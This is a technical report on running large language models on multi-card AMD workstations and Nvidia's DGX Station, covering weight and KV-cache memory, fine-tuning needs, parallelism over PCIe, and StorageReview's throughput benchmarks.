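Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 NVFP4* describes a 465 GB file of GLM-5.3 in NVFP4, a 4-bit format made for Nvidia's chips. The file stores only the experts at 4 bits and keeps about 29 billion other weights at 16 bits. AMD has published a version of the preceding model, GLM-5.2, in the MXFP4 format, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.2*. MXFP4 has fewer scale factors than NVFP4, so converting only GLM-5.3's experts to MXFP4 would give a file of about 440 GB.

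The owner of a two-card machine would often have to choose between precision and model size. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* lists the model's standard 8-bit weights at 306 GiB, or 329 GB, which is too large for two cards in either unit. The owner would need a 4-bit version or two more cards. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits more easily. Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* offers thirteen versions from 70 to 162 GB, and even the largest leaves more than 100 GB free.

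The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so a four-card Halo Station would have to keep about 1 TB of it in system memory. With 512 GB of system memory, the machine could not load the model. Even Unsloth's 1-bit version takes 594 GB, and it reaches a "top-1 accuracy" of about 79% (Unsloth, *Kimi K3*), which probably means that its first choice of token matches the original model's about four times out of five.

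### Why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is larger than its name suggests

DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1 Flash as a model with 552 billion parameters. At 4.6 bits per weight that would be 317 GB, but the file is 511 GB. The difference comes mostly from a component called Engram, a set of lookup tables with another 196 billion parameters, which DeepSeek does not include in the headline figure. vLLM breaks down the file as follows:

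| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Experts, in 4 bits | 279 GB |
| Engram lookup tables, in 8 bits | 197 GB |
| Scale factors | 24 GB |
| Attention, embeddings and other parts | 12 GB |

Unlike the rest of the model, Engram uses lookup tables. At two of the 40 layers, the software takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each group into row numbers, and fetches those rows. It reads a tiny fraction of the tables for each token, so slow memory has little effect on speed. vLLM can keep the tables in system memory without changing the model's output.

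This suits the Halo Station well. vLLM runs the model this way on four Nvidia H200 accelerators, which have 141 GB each, almost the same as the MI350P. The remaining weights take up 87 GB per card. An even split would put about 77 GB on each, so the software probably copies some parts of the model to every card.

### How much text, and how many users

Once the weights are in place, the KV cache determines how many users or agents the machine has room for:

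users = memory left per card ÷ (cache bytes per token × tokens per user)

DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash to keep this cache small. Its model card, copied in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. At that rate, a 100,000-token text, about the length of a novel, takes up 89 MB.

On the four H200s, vLLM has 41 GB per card for the cache, enough for about 20 million tokens. That is roughly 2,070 bytes per token, more than twice DeepSeek's figure, possibly because vLLM stores the cache in 8 bits instead of 4 on these cards. At that rate, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 207 MB.

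The biggest unknown for the Halo Station is how much working space each card needs. The H200s appear to need about 10 GB. vLLM's figures for the failed MI300X run imply about 44 GB, although that run split the model between two cards instead of four. The MI350P is a newer chip that handles 4-bit weights directly, so it may need less. The table shows both cases, assuming 144 GiB per card with 10% left unused.

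| Per card | Working space as on the H200 | Working space as on the MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 139 GB | 139 GB |
| Weights | 87 GB | 87 GB |
| Working space | 10 GB | 44 GB |
| Left for the KV cache | 42 GB | 8 GB |
| Tokens in the cache | 20 million | 4 million |
| Users with 100,000 tokens each | 200 | 40 |

AMD's "hundreds of agents" are therefore plausible as far as memory goes, at least with this model and well-tuned software. An older type of cache would need too much memory. At the 0.25 MB per token of the example model in the first section, all four cards together would have room for only six such users, even in the better case. Agents that fit in memory could still run slowly, since 200 working at once would share the same bandwidth and computing power.

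System memory could hold the caches of agents that are waiting, for example while a tool compiles code. vLLM can copy a cache out of accelerator memory and reload it later. Its developers used 1,199 GiB of system memory for this when they ran Kimi K2.6 on four of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. At PCIe's 64 GB/s, a card could reload the 207 MB cache from the DeepSeek example in about 3 milliseconds, and Kimi's 7 GB cache for the same length of text in 0.11 seconds. Processing the text again would usually take much longer. For buyers who plan to run many agents, storing caches may be a better use of 2 TB than loading a model that is too big for the cards.

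### What fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on the owner's examples, such as a company's own code or documents. The 16 bytes per weight that training commonly takes are made up of:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction calculated from the latest examples;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small corrections do not vanish in rounding;
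- 8 bytes for two running averages of past corrections.

At that rate, 576 GB is enough for at most 36 billion weights, and 288 GB for 18 billion. Qwen3.8 27B, a small model that uses all its weights for every token, would need 432 GB, so it would fit in four cards but not in two.

Training also saves intermediate results that a model normally discards, because they are needed to calculate the gradients. One way to save space is to keep only the output of each layer and recalculate the rest. A model with 64 layers, each of which outputs 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, would then store 640,000 bytes per token, or about 20 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

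Using system memory as well can make room to train larger models. The precise copies and running averages, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes per weight, are needed only when the software updates the weights, so they can stay in system memory. A model with 120 billion weights would then need 480 GB on the cards and 1,440 GB in system memory. Reading and rewriting those 1,440 GB would take at least seven seconds per update, which is tolerable if each update covers many examples.

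A method called LoRA uses less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a layer with a 5,000 × 5,000 table of weights, 25 million in all, LoRA adds two narrow tables, one of 5,000 × 32 and one of 32 × 5,000, whose product has the same shape. Together they contain 320,000 weights, 1.3% as many as the original table, and only these need the full 16 bytes each. The width of 32 is called the rank. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a rank-32 addition to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and takes its strong results as a sign that LoRA is still useful.

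For a model of that size, the unchanged weights take 54 GB at 16 bits and the addition takes about 6 GB, so a single MI350P would have plenty of room. Much larger models are harder to fit: GLM-5.3 takes up 465 GB before any training, and additions to all its weights at the same ratio would take about 155 GB more. Additions to only the 29 billion weights outside the experts would take about 6 GB and might fit. Some fine-tuning tools also need the 16-bit version of a model, which is about 2 TB for Kimi K2.6, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

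Training a large model from scratch is out of reach because it would take too long. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per active weight for each token, which gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Four MI350P cards running at AMD's delivered BF16 speed would need about 48 years to complete them.

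## How several cards run one model

When a model needs more memory than one card's 144 GB, the software must split it across two or four cards, which then exchange intermediate results as the model runs. The time this exchange takes depends on the connection between the cards and on how the software divides the work.

### The path between cards

AMD's brochure for the MI350P lists a single connection, a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link rated at 128 GB/s. The rating combines both directions, and such a link carries 64 GB/s each way, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Each direction therefore has about a sixtieth of the card's memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome says the MI350P's biggest compromise is arguably that it lacks the MI350X's direct links, and concludes that eight of the cards are better suited to running eight models than one large one. The DGX Station largely avoids the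 problem because it has one big accelerator, joined to its processor by Nvidia's faster NVLink-C2C.

A workstation version of the card could still have direct links, but AMD's product page doesn't list any. Without them, the cards in the Halo Station would have to communicate over PCIe.

In the simplest layout, each card's 16 lanes run straight to the processor. To send data to card B, card A reads it from its own memory and passes it over its lanes to the processor chip, which forwards it over B's lanes into B's memory. This is called a peer-to-peer transfer, and the processor's cores do not have to handle the data. If the motherboard or driver does not allow peer-to-peer transfers, card A writes the data to system memory and card B fetches it from there, which adds a step and uses some of the processor's memory bandwidth.

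Some servers put PCIe switches between the cards and the processor, so that cards on the same switch can exchange data without going through the processor. ServeTheHome saw one such server, the ASUS ESC8000A-E13, with eight MI350P cards at the Computex trade show. The Threadripper has enough PCIe lanes to connect four cards directly, so the Halo Station doesn't need a switch.

A card takes at least 16 milliseconds to read a gigabyte of weights from system memory over its PCIe lanes, but 0.25 milliseconds to read it from its own memory. *TD-Pipe* (2025) warns that PCIe gets congested when several accelerators move data to system memory at once. Congestion should be fairly limited on the Halo Station, because each card has its own lanes and four cards reading at full speed would use 256 of the roughly 410 GB/s that system memory can supply.

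PCIe delivers less than its rated speed, sometimes much less. Puget Systems, an American workstation maker, measured 27.6 GB/s between two of AMD's Radeon cards. Its article lists the slots as PCIe 5.0, but the computer's older Threadripper supports only PCIe 4.0, so this was probably 86% of a 32 GB/s maximum. The same percentage of PCIe 5.0's maximum would be 55 GB/s. But a user replying to *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)*, a test report on Hugging Face, reached only about 28 GB/s between two Nvidia workstation cards on full PCIe 5.0 links. The Halo Station's cards will probably exchange data at between 28 and 55 GB/s.

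### Splitting by layers

The simplest way to divide a model is to give each card a group of consecutive layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. With 61 layers, three cards would hold 15 each and the fourth 16. Each card runs its layers and sends the result, one list of numbers per token, to the next card. Four cards need only three of these transfers per token, plus a tiny one to return the finished token to the first card. Each card stores the KV cache for its own layers only.

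The drawback is that, with a single user, each card works only about a quarter of the time. Each card has to wait for the one before it to finish, and the first can't start the next token until the fourth has produced the current one. Four cards therefore produce text no faster than one card would if it had enough memory.

Several users can fill the gaps, because the first card can start on another user's token while the second is busy. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, give the share of time that cards spend idle as:

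idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (W + P − 1)

When separate pieces of work pass through four cards in turn, the cards are idle 75% of the time with one piece, 27% with eight and 9% with 32. But each card has to read its weights again for every piece. Sending eight users' tokens through separately therefore keeps the cards busy but loses the benefit of batching, where a card reads its weights once for all eight users.

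### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the cards, so they all work on the same token at the same time. The tiny layer from the first section took in 1, 2 and 3, and its two rows of weights were (2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2). Suppose card A holds the weights for the first two inputs and card B holds those for the third. Card A calculates 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and 1×1 + 2×3 = 7. Card B calculates 3×1 = 3 and 3×2 = 6. Each card has only part of each output, and adding their results gives the correct outputs, 7 and 13.

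The cards must therefore add up their partial results before the model can continue, an exchange called an all-reduce. Most models need two per layer, one after attention and one after the block that contains the experts, and the cards sit idle during each exchange. But with four cards, each reads only a quarter of the weights, and all four read at once, so even a single user benefits from their combined memory bandwidth.

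### Splitting by experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the software can also keep each expert whole and put a quarter of them on each card. It either copies the remaining weights to every card or splits them among the cards. When the routing component selects experts for a token, the software sends that token's list of numbers to the cards that hold those experts and collects the results.

The work rarely divides evenly. If a model selects eight experts at random, the chance that each of four cards gets exactly two is only about 4%. Usually one card runs three or more while others wait. Large batches even out the load but increase the traffic. jianyuh's *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* notes that the method works well in Nvidia's largest systems, where 72 accelerators share fast direct links, and that tensor parallelism suits small batches better.

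### What tensor parallelism costs over PCIe

Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, and each token passes between them as a list of 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the list takes up 14,336 bytes.

Cards commonly add up their lists by passing parts of them around a ring. Each of the four cards cuts its list into four parts. In each of three steps, every card sends one part to the next card, which adds its own version of that part. Each card then holds the finished sum of one part. In three more steps, the cards pass the finished parts around until all of them have the whole summed list. Each card sends a quarter of the list six times, or 1.5 times the list in total. With N cards, each card sends 2(N − 1)/N times the list.

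*KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator that predicts how fast language models run, estimates the time for each exchange from this factor:

time = fixed delay + 2(N − 1)/N × list size ÷ link speed

The formula closely fitted measurements over both PCIe and NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between accelerators. With two exchanges in each of the 61 layers, every card sends this much data per token:

61 × 2 × 1.5 × 14,336 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB

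At 28 GB/s this takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the volume hardly matters when one user is waiting for an answer. The fixed delay matters far more because each token requires 122 successive exchanges. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, timed small all-reduces on four Nvidia GB200 accelerators connected by NVLink. The standard ring took 11 microseconds (millionths of a second) and their own version took 2.37. Over 122 exchanges, that adds up to 1.3 milliseconds for the ring and 0.3 for their version. PCIe will probably be slower, so the table below cautiously assumes 30 microseconds per exchange.

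| Four cards, tensor parallelism | One token in decode | Prompt of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent by each card | 2.6 MB | 21 GB |
| Transfer time at 55 GB/s | 0.05 ms | 390 ms |
| Transfer time at 28 GB/s | 0.09 ms | 770 ms |
| Fixed delays at 11 microseconds each | 1.3 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Fixed delays at 30 microseconds each | 3.7 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Reading weights or doing the arithmetic | 1.3 ms | 57 ms |

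The last row assumes AMD's delivered speeds, 32 billion active weights at 4.6 bits each, and enough accelerator memory for the whole model. It leaves out attention.

In decode, the exchanges take at least as long as reading the weights, even with NVLink's 11-microsecond delay. If the cards instead took turns on groups of layers, reading the same weights would take 5.1 milliseconds per token, so tensor parallelism is still faster for a single user as long as each exchange takes less than about 31 microseconds.

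Software can cut the delay by sending more data. In a "one-shot" all-reduce, each card sends its entire list to the other three, then adds up everything it receives. This doubles the volume compared with the ring but needs one round of waiting instead of six. Shen and colleagues also removed the barriers, points in the program where every card waits for a signal from all the others, because each barrier took more than a microsecond. The team says most of its techniques would work on other makers' accelerators, as long as one card can write directly into another's memory.

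The delay also rules out tensor parallelism between distant computers. *PipeAxes* (2026) calculates that a network with a 30-millisecond round trip would add 2.2 to 3.8 seconds to every token for models with 36 to 64 layers.

In prefill, the delay comes mainly from the volume of data the cards exchange. They would spend 390 to 770 milliseconds sending data and 57 milliseconds on arithmetic. Programs can overlap the two by processing one part of the prompt while sending data for another, but this would save at most 57 milliseconds.

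Splitting by layers looks better here, even if the cards take turns. The arithmetic would take about 230 milliseconds, and each of the three 117 MB transfers would take about 2 milliseconds at 55 GB/s. This advantage depends on the cards reaching AMD's delivered speed. If the arithmetic took more than about 2.2 times as long, tensor parallelism would be faster at 55 GB/s. The arithmetic could easily be that slow in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert handles only a small part of the prompt.

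Sending the numbers in fewer bits would also help. *PipeAxes* shrinks the data passed between layer groups in an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 KiB to 2.13 KiB per token. For tensor parallelism, exchanging 8-bit numbers would halve the 21 GB, but rounding at 122 points could affect the model's answers.

The best split therefore depends on the job. *gLLM* (2025) recommends tensor parallelism when few requests arrive and layer groups when total output matters most. An agent that repeatedly reads long new documents may also run better with layer groups, even if nothing else is using the machine.

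### Measurements from comparable machines

Exchanges between cards take considerable time even over direct links. Mirzaei and Mitra tested a server with eight Nvidia A100 accelerators connected by NVLink at 600 GB/s. Exchanges took 30 to 40% of decode time, and the links carried only about 150 GB/s because the messages were so small. On four Nvidia L20 cards connected only by PCIe, *EcoServe* (2025) found that communication took nearly half of the total time for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. The models and accelerators differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but PCIe seems to slow the system much less than the difference in bandwidth would suggest.

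*Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) compares NVLink and PCIe in one server, whose RTX A5000 cards use NVLink within pairs and PCIe between pairs. The two links delivered similar speeds at the message sizes tested.

Peer-to-peer transfer made only a modest difference in two tests with pairs of consumer cards. *Budget Dual RTX 5060 Ti* reports 8 to 14% more output with it on very slow links of four PCIe 3.0 lanes. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports an average gain of 2.7%, after an earlier coding test ran 5 to 7% slower with the feature on. Four cards exchange more data than two, so they may gain more. Google Cloud, which rents out machines with PCIe-only RTX PRO 6000 cards, describes the all-reduce as a significant bottleneck and developed its own software to speed it up.

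Puget's test is the closest to the Halo Station in software and card brand. The company ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model that uses all its weights for every token, on two AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700 cards, each with 32 GB of memory and 640 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

| Two Radeon cards | Tokens/s, one user | Tokens/s, eight users |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, standard vLLM, 8-bit | 15.9 | 156.2 |
| Tensor parallelism, tuned vLLM, 8-bit | 32.0 | 198.8 |
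| The same with multi-token prediction | 62.8 | 320.2 |
| Layer groups, llama.cpp, 4-bit | 23.4 | 56.0 |

Tuning the software doubled the single-user speed on the same hardware, so PCIe can't have been the main limit in the standard version. Multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, almost doubled the speed again. This suits slow links because one round of exchanges between the cards can produce more than one token.

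The layer-group setup was faster than standard vLLM for one user, partly because its weights took half the space, but its output stopped growing at four users. Its two cards together drew about 350 W regardless of the number of users, compared with 480 W for standard tensor parallelism with eight users. This suggests that the cards in the layer-group setup were still largely taking turns. Some of this may be due to llama.cpp, which is meant more for individual users than for serving groups.

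Puget first reported that tensor parallelism did not work on these cards, but corrected the article after tracing the failure to the virtual machine (a simulated computer) in which it had run the test. Buyers who plan to divide a Halo Station into virtual machines may want to check that tensor parallelism works in them before relying on it.

The Hugging Face report describes a March 2026 test on a machine closer in size to the four-card Halo Station. It ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four RTX PRO 6000 cards with 96 GB each. Tensor parallelism across all four cards produced 50.5 tokens per second. Using tensor parallelism within each pair of cards and dividing the layers between the pairs produced 49. The results are so close that the type of split probably wasn't what limited the speed. The report attributes the limit to faulty software for 4-bit arithmetic and estimates that 100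 to 150 tokens per second should be possible.

Splitting by experts managed only 1.4 to 2.6 tokens per second, which the author calls "catastrophic on PCIe". PCIe alone can hardly explain speeds this low. If the around 120 exchanges per token took up all the time, each would have lasted 3 to 6 milliseconds, more than a hundred times the delay assumed above. A matching post, *SM120 (RTX PRO 6000) NVFP4 MoE Performance Report*, shows that the machine ran Linux inside Windows with peer-to-peer transfer turned off, so the result is more a warning about the software setup than a measure of what the method can do.

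Exxact's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell LLM Inference Benchmark* reports 20.4 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on two cards and little improvement from adding more. Exxact, which sells multi-card machines, attributes this to PCIe. But its tests used Ollama, which normally splits models by layers. With that method, extra cards add memory but don't make a single answer faster.

AMD submitted MI350P results to MLPerf Inference v6.1, an industry benchmark released on 16 September 2026. According to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, its single-server runs used eight accelerators. Two of the test models, Llama 2 70B and gpt-oss-120b, are small enough to fit on one MI350P. Each of the eight cards could run its own complete copy, so a high score on either model would be little evidence of how well the cards share a larger one.

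### When each card can run its own model

Cards that each run a complete copy of a model don't need to exchange data. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at about 105 GB, fits on one MI350P. Four cards, each with its own copy, could serve four groups of agents and produce up to four times as much text as one card, but no agent would get its answer sooner. CloudRift's *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* also used multiple copies, along with tensor parallelism, to get the highest total output from its test machines.

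The extra copies take up memory that the KV cache could use. Each card has 139 GB of usable memory, including 10 GB of working space. A full copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on each card leaves 24 GB per card for the cache, or 96 GB across the machine. Splitting a single copy over four cards would leave about 410 GB. Separate copies therefore suit many agents with short texts, but agents with very long histories may need the split version.

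A model slightly too large for one card can run as two copies, each split across a pair of cards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 162 GB, would fit this way. Using tensor parallelism across two cards instead of four lowers the ring factor from 1.5 to 1, so each card sends a third less data and each exchange takes fewer steps.

The cards can also do different jobs. One card could process prompts while the others generate answers, so a long prompt from one agent would not delay the other agents. The first card would have to send each prompt's KV cache to another card, but only once. Based on the cache size that *PipeAxes* gives for Qwen3-32B, a prompt of about 32,000 tokens produces 8.6 GB of cache, which would take 0.16 seconds to send at 55 GB/s.

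With separate copies, the software must also track which card holds each agent's cache. If it sends an agent's next request to a different card, that card must either fetch the cache over PCIe or process the entire history again.

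## Nvidia's DGX Station: its design and measured performance

Nvidia builds the DGX Station around a single large accelerator, so most models run on it without passing data between cards. A model too large for the accelerator's 252 GB of memory can also use system memory, over a link much faster than PCIe. In the most detailed published test, models that fit in accelerator memory ran very fast, while those with a third or more of their weights in system memory ran several times slower.

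### One accelerator and one processor

The two main chips share a board that Nvidia calls the GB300 Grace Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip. The B300 accelerator has two large dies joined by a 10 TB/s connection, and programs treat them as one chip. The Grace processor has 72 cores designed by Arm. Software compiled for AMD's and Intel's x86 processors needs an Arm version to run on Grace.

NVIDIA gives these figures for the memory and the link:

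| Part | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM3E) | 252 GB | 7,100 GB/s |
| System memory (LPDDR5X) | 496 GB | 396 GB/s |
| Link between the chips (NVLink-C2C) | n/a | 900 GB/s, both directions combined |

Heise's *Blackwell Ultra* listed 288 GB of accelerator memory when ASUS first presented its version of the DGX Station. The missing 36 GB would equal one memory stack of the size AMD uses, so Nvidia may have left out or disabled one stack.

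Nvidia supplies the board and the software, while computer makers add the case, cooling, power supply and drives. The makers include ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, MSI and Supermicro (Klotz, 2026, *Nvidia launches DGX Station with its bleeding-edge GB300 Grace Blackwell Superchip*). Their machines all use the same chips, so they should differ more in noise and service than in speed. MSI (2026) announced on 28 August that its version, the XpertStation WS300, was shipping. *DGX Station profile* (Turland, 2026) put the price of a DGX Station at about $100,000.

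The machine comes with Ubuntu Linux. Nvidia has also announced a Windows edition, developed with Microsoft. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Station For Windows Puts Trillion-Parameter Blackwell AI Supercomputing* presents this edition as a way into companies that run mostly Windows computers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Érkezik a Windows-alapú NVIDIA DGX Station* (2026) gives its expected release as the fourth quarter of 2026, with the same chips and memory.

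Nvidia's headline speed of 20 petaFLOPS, or 20,000 TFLOPS, applies to 4-bit numbers with structured sparsity. Without sparsity the peak is 15,000 TFLOPS. StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review*, the main independent test of the machine, measured how much of the peak a plain matrix multiplication can reach:

| Format | Peak without sparsity | Best measured | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
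| BF16 | 2,500 TFLOPS | 1,967 TFLOPS | 79% |
| FP8 | 5,000 TFLOPS | 3,909 TFLOPS | 78% |
| NVFP4 | 15,000 TFLOPS | 6,134 TFLOPS | 41% |

The reviewers tested many matrix sizes and reported the best result for each format, which is the more favorable of the two methods Masters describes. Even so, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised the speed by only 57%, although the rated speed triples. The B300 is slow at 64-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 1.3 TFLOPS, so it suits AI much better than simulations that need high precision.

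### Power and the 20 A circuit

Nvidia rates the whole machine at 1,600 W. At 120 V, that is more than 13 A before losses in the power supply, but the 80% rule limits continuous load on a 15 A American circuit to 12 A. StorageReview says the machine needs a dedicated 20 A circuit in North America, and Supermicro specifies the matching outlet for its version. A two-card Halo Station would need the same kind of circuit. On mains below 115 V, as in Japan, MSI's power supply provides at most 1,300 W.

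The accelerator alone can use most of this power. StorageReview saw it draw 1,292 W, with a peak temperature of 71 °C. MSI cools both chips, the system memory and the network chip with a liquid loop and two large radiators.

Adding a graphics card leaves less power for the accelerator. Many buyers will want one, because the built-in video output reaches only 1,024 × 768 pixels and Nvidia intends it for system management. The options go up to the RTX PRO 6000, a 600 W workstation card. When that card is busy, Nvidia's software lowers the GB300's power limit before raising the card's, which can slow the B300. Robotics teams might notice this most, since they may run a simulation on the graphics card while training on the B300.

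### What coherent memory buys

In an ordinary workstation, the processor and accelerator each have their own memory. A program usually copies data over PCIe before the accelerator works on it, and has to track which copy is current. In the DGX Station, each chip can read and write the other's memory directly, and the hardware keeps temporary copies consistent, a property called coherence. Nvidia advertises 748 GB of memory, which is the total for both chips.

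A developer can therefore load a model larger than 252 GB without splitting it between accelerators. Data also moves from system memory to the accelerator about six times as fast as PCIe 5.0 would allow. StorageReview measured the main routes with NVBandwidth, an Nvidia test program:

| Route | Measured speed |
|---|---|
| Accelerator reading its own memory | 6,875 GB/s |
| System memory to accelerator | 390 GB/s |
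| Accelerator to system memory | 382 GB/s |

The link is rated at 450 GB/s in each direction, but system memory can supply only 396 GB/s, so a faster link would make almost no difference. When data moved both ways at once, the speed dropped to 253 or 192 GB/s, depending on the copying method. The lower figure is about half the one-way speed, as expected if both directions compete for the same memory. Turland reports that the link also fell well short of 900 GB/s in a two-way test by Stas Bekman, an engineer who worked with a DGX Station at the data company Snowflake. Competition for memory may explain that result too.

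Coherence does not make the slower memory any faster. If the accelerator reads from the two memories in turn, the time per token is at least:

time per token = GB from accelerator memory ÷ 6,875 + GB from system memory ÷ 390

If a model reads 20 GB of weights per token, all from accelerator memory, each token takes 2.9 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 344 tokens per second. Moving a tenth of those reads to system memory lowers the limit to 129, and moving half lowers it to 37. A program that reads from both memories at once could do somewhat better, but the reads from system memory would still take most of the time.

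Nvidia says the DGX Station supports models of up to a trillion parameters. In *Memory clarification issue on DGX station*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a prospective buyer questioned this, fearing that a model of that size would run at the speed of the system memory. The capacity claim is sound, because a model can use both the GPU memory and the slower system memory. The concern about speed is partly right, because a 595 GB model like Kimi K2.6 would have to keep at least 343 GB, well over half of its weights, in system memory.

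Developers therefore still need to decide which weights go where. In *What 2x GH200 delivers*, dnhkng reached the same conclusion after testing a computer with two of Nvidia's older Grace Hopper chip pairs. When a model spills into system memory, where its weights are placed can matter more than which program runs it.

### Linking two machines

Buyers can connect two DGX Stations through their built-in network chips, and Nvidia advertises the pair as having more than 1.4 TB of coherent memory. Each machine has two network ports of 400 gigabits per second, which together carry 100 gigabytes per second. (Nvidia's data sheet gives 800 GB/s, but given the port speeds, the unit should be gigabits.) One machine would thus access the other's memory at about a quarter of the speed of its own system memory.

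The second accelerator is probably the bigger benefit. Two machines have 504 GB of accelerator memory, enough for the 433 GB version of GLM-5.2 that StorageReview had to spread across both memories in one machine. Splitting the model by layers would suit the network link. The reviewers tested a single machine, so it is unclear how much faster a pair would run GLM-5.2.

### How StorageReview tested language models

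StorageReview ran its tests in August 2026 on a machine that MSI hosted. The reviewers worked remotely but controlled all the software. The machine had no graphics card sharing the available power.

They served each model with vLLM and gradually increased the number of simultaneous requests. In one set of requests, each had a 512-token prompt and a 512-token answer. In the other, each had an 8,192-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, which is closer to a user asking about a long document. The speeds below count only answer tokens, summed across all users, but the time includes processing the prompts.

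| Model | Weights in system memory | Short prompts, one user | Short prompts, many users | Long prompts, one user | Long prompts, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 149 | 1,766 (32 users) | 146 | 949 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | None | 193 | 4,801 (128 users) | 195 | 1,743 (64 users) |
| MiniMax M3 | 21 GB | 197 | 1,041 (32 users) | 171 | 278 (2 users) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra 550B | 114 GB | 43 | 168 (32 users) | 44 | 122 (2 users) |
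| GLM-5.2 | 216 GB | 36 | 139 (32 users) | 35 | 118 |

The 4-bit version of MiniMax M2.7 takes up 125 GB, which leaves plenty of room for the KV cache. With 128 users, each would get about 38 tokens per second, so an agent could write a 2,000-token answer in under a minute. With 32 users on GLM-5.2, each would get about 4 tokens per second. That is close to reading speed, but the same answer would take almost eight minutes.

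MiniMax M3's 233 GB of weights are smaller than the accelerator's 252 GB of memory, but vLLM also needed room for the cache and working space, so the reviewers moved some experts to system memory. This did little harm with short prompts, but with long ones total output peaked at two users and fell with four. Nemotron's output fell more sharply, from 122 tokens per second with two users to 78 with four, which StorageReview attributes to long prompts filling the cache.

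A team that works with long documents may therefore run out of fast memory while much of the 748 GB is still free. Moving waiting agents' caches to system memory would help only partly, because the accelerator needs quick access to the caches it is using.

StorageReview concludes that moving experts from system memory was the main limit for GLM-5.2, because short and long prompts gave such similar speeds. A rough calculation supports this. For one user, the longer prompt added only about a second to an answer that took almost half a minute. Processing an 8,192-token prompt probably uses nearly every expert, but reading all 216 GB from system memory once takes 0.55 seconds, whereas generating the answer (decode) requires fetching experts again for every few tokens.

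### Why the larger models' results are best cases

The tests of MiniMax M3, Nemotron and GLM-5.2 used speculative decoding, in which the main model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Multi-token prediction, which sped up Puget's Radeon cards, is one form of it.

In normal use, the software discards wrongly guessed tokens. StorageReview instead set its software to accept a fixed number of guessed tokens every time, three for MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 and five for Nemotron. This makes the tests repeatable but gives speeds that real text will rarely match.

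If each pass produced three tokens, GLM-5.2 ran only 12 passes per second to reach 36 tokens per second. By the same calculation, Nemotron ran about 9 passes per second. If every speculative guess were wrong, GLM-5.2 would produce about 12 tokens per second. Turning speculative decoding off would then increase the speed, because a pass for one token needs fewer experts than a pass that checks several.

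Turland gathered some earlier figures that fall within these ranges. One of the people who ran a 4-bit version of GLM on a DGX Station at a conference reported about 25 tokens per second on the first attempt. An Nvidia representative reported about 35 tokens per second for Nemotron with one user. Neither figure came with full test conditions, so they agree only loosely with the ranges.

The conference team later reached about 60 tokens per second, but apparently with a version of GLM-5.2 from which a developer had removed about a third of the experts. Removing experts reduces the amount of data fetched from system memory, but it can also lower the quality of the answers. For Kimi 2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, the Nvidia representative quoted a total of 40 to 50 tokens per second for all users. If that figure is right, the machine can run a model of that size fast enough for one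 or two people, but it would be slow for a whole team.

The DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 results don't appear to depend on forced guesses, but they show a different limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, so even at one byte per weight, memory bandwidth would allow about 550 tokens per second, but the machine produced 149. Mistral Small 24B, which uses all its weights for each token, reached 169 tokens per second at 8 bits, or 57% of its ceiling of about 296. Mixture-of-experts models read less data per token, so fixed delays, such as starting the many small programs on the accelerator, probably take a larger share of the time.

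### Compared with Nvidia's smaller machines

StorageReview also ran smaller models on an RTX PRO 6000 card and on the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small AI desktop. This table shows the highest total output, in tokens per second, with short prompts:

| Model | DGX Station | RTX PRO 6000 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22,161 | 9,000 | 1,469 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9,294 | 3,384 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 28,698 | 12,269 | 2,009 |
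| Mistral Small 24B, 8-bit | 11,157 | 3,779 | 585 |

The DGX Station produced 2.3 to 3 times as many tokens per second as the card. The gap was smaller for a single user of Qwen3 Coder 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 310 tokens per second on the DGX Station and 208 on the card. For GPT-OSS-120B with long prompts, the DGX Station was almost six times as fast, because the card's 96 GB of memory left little room for the cache.

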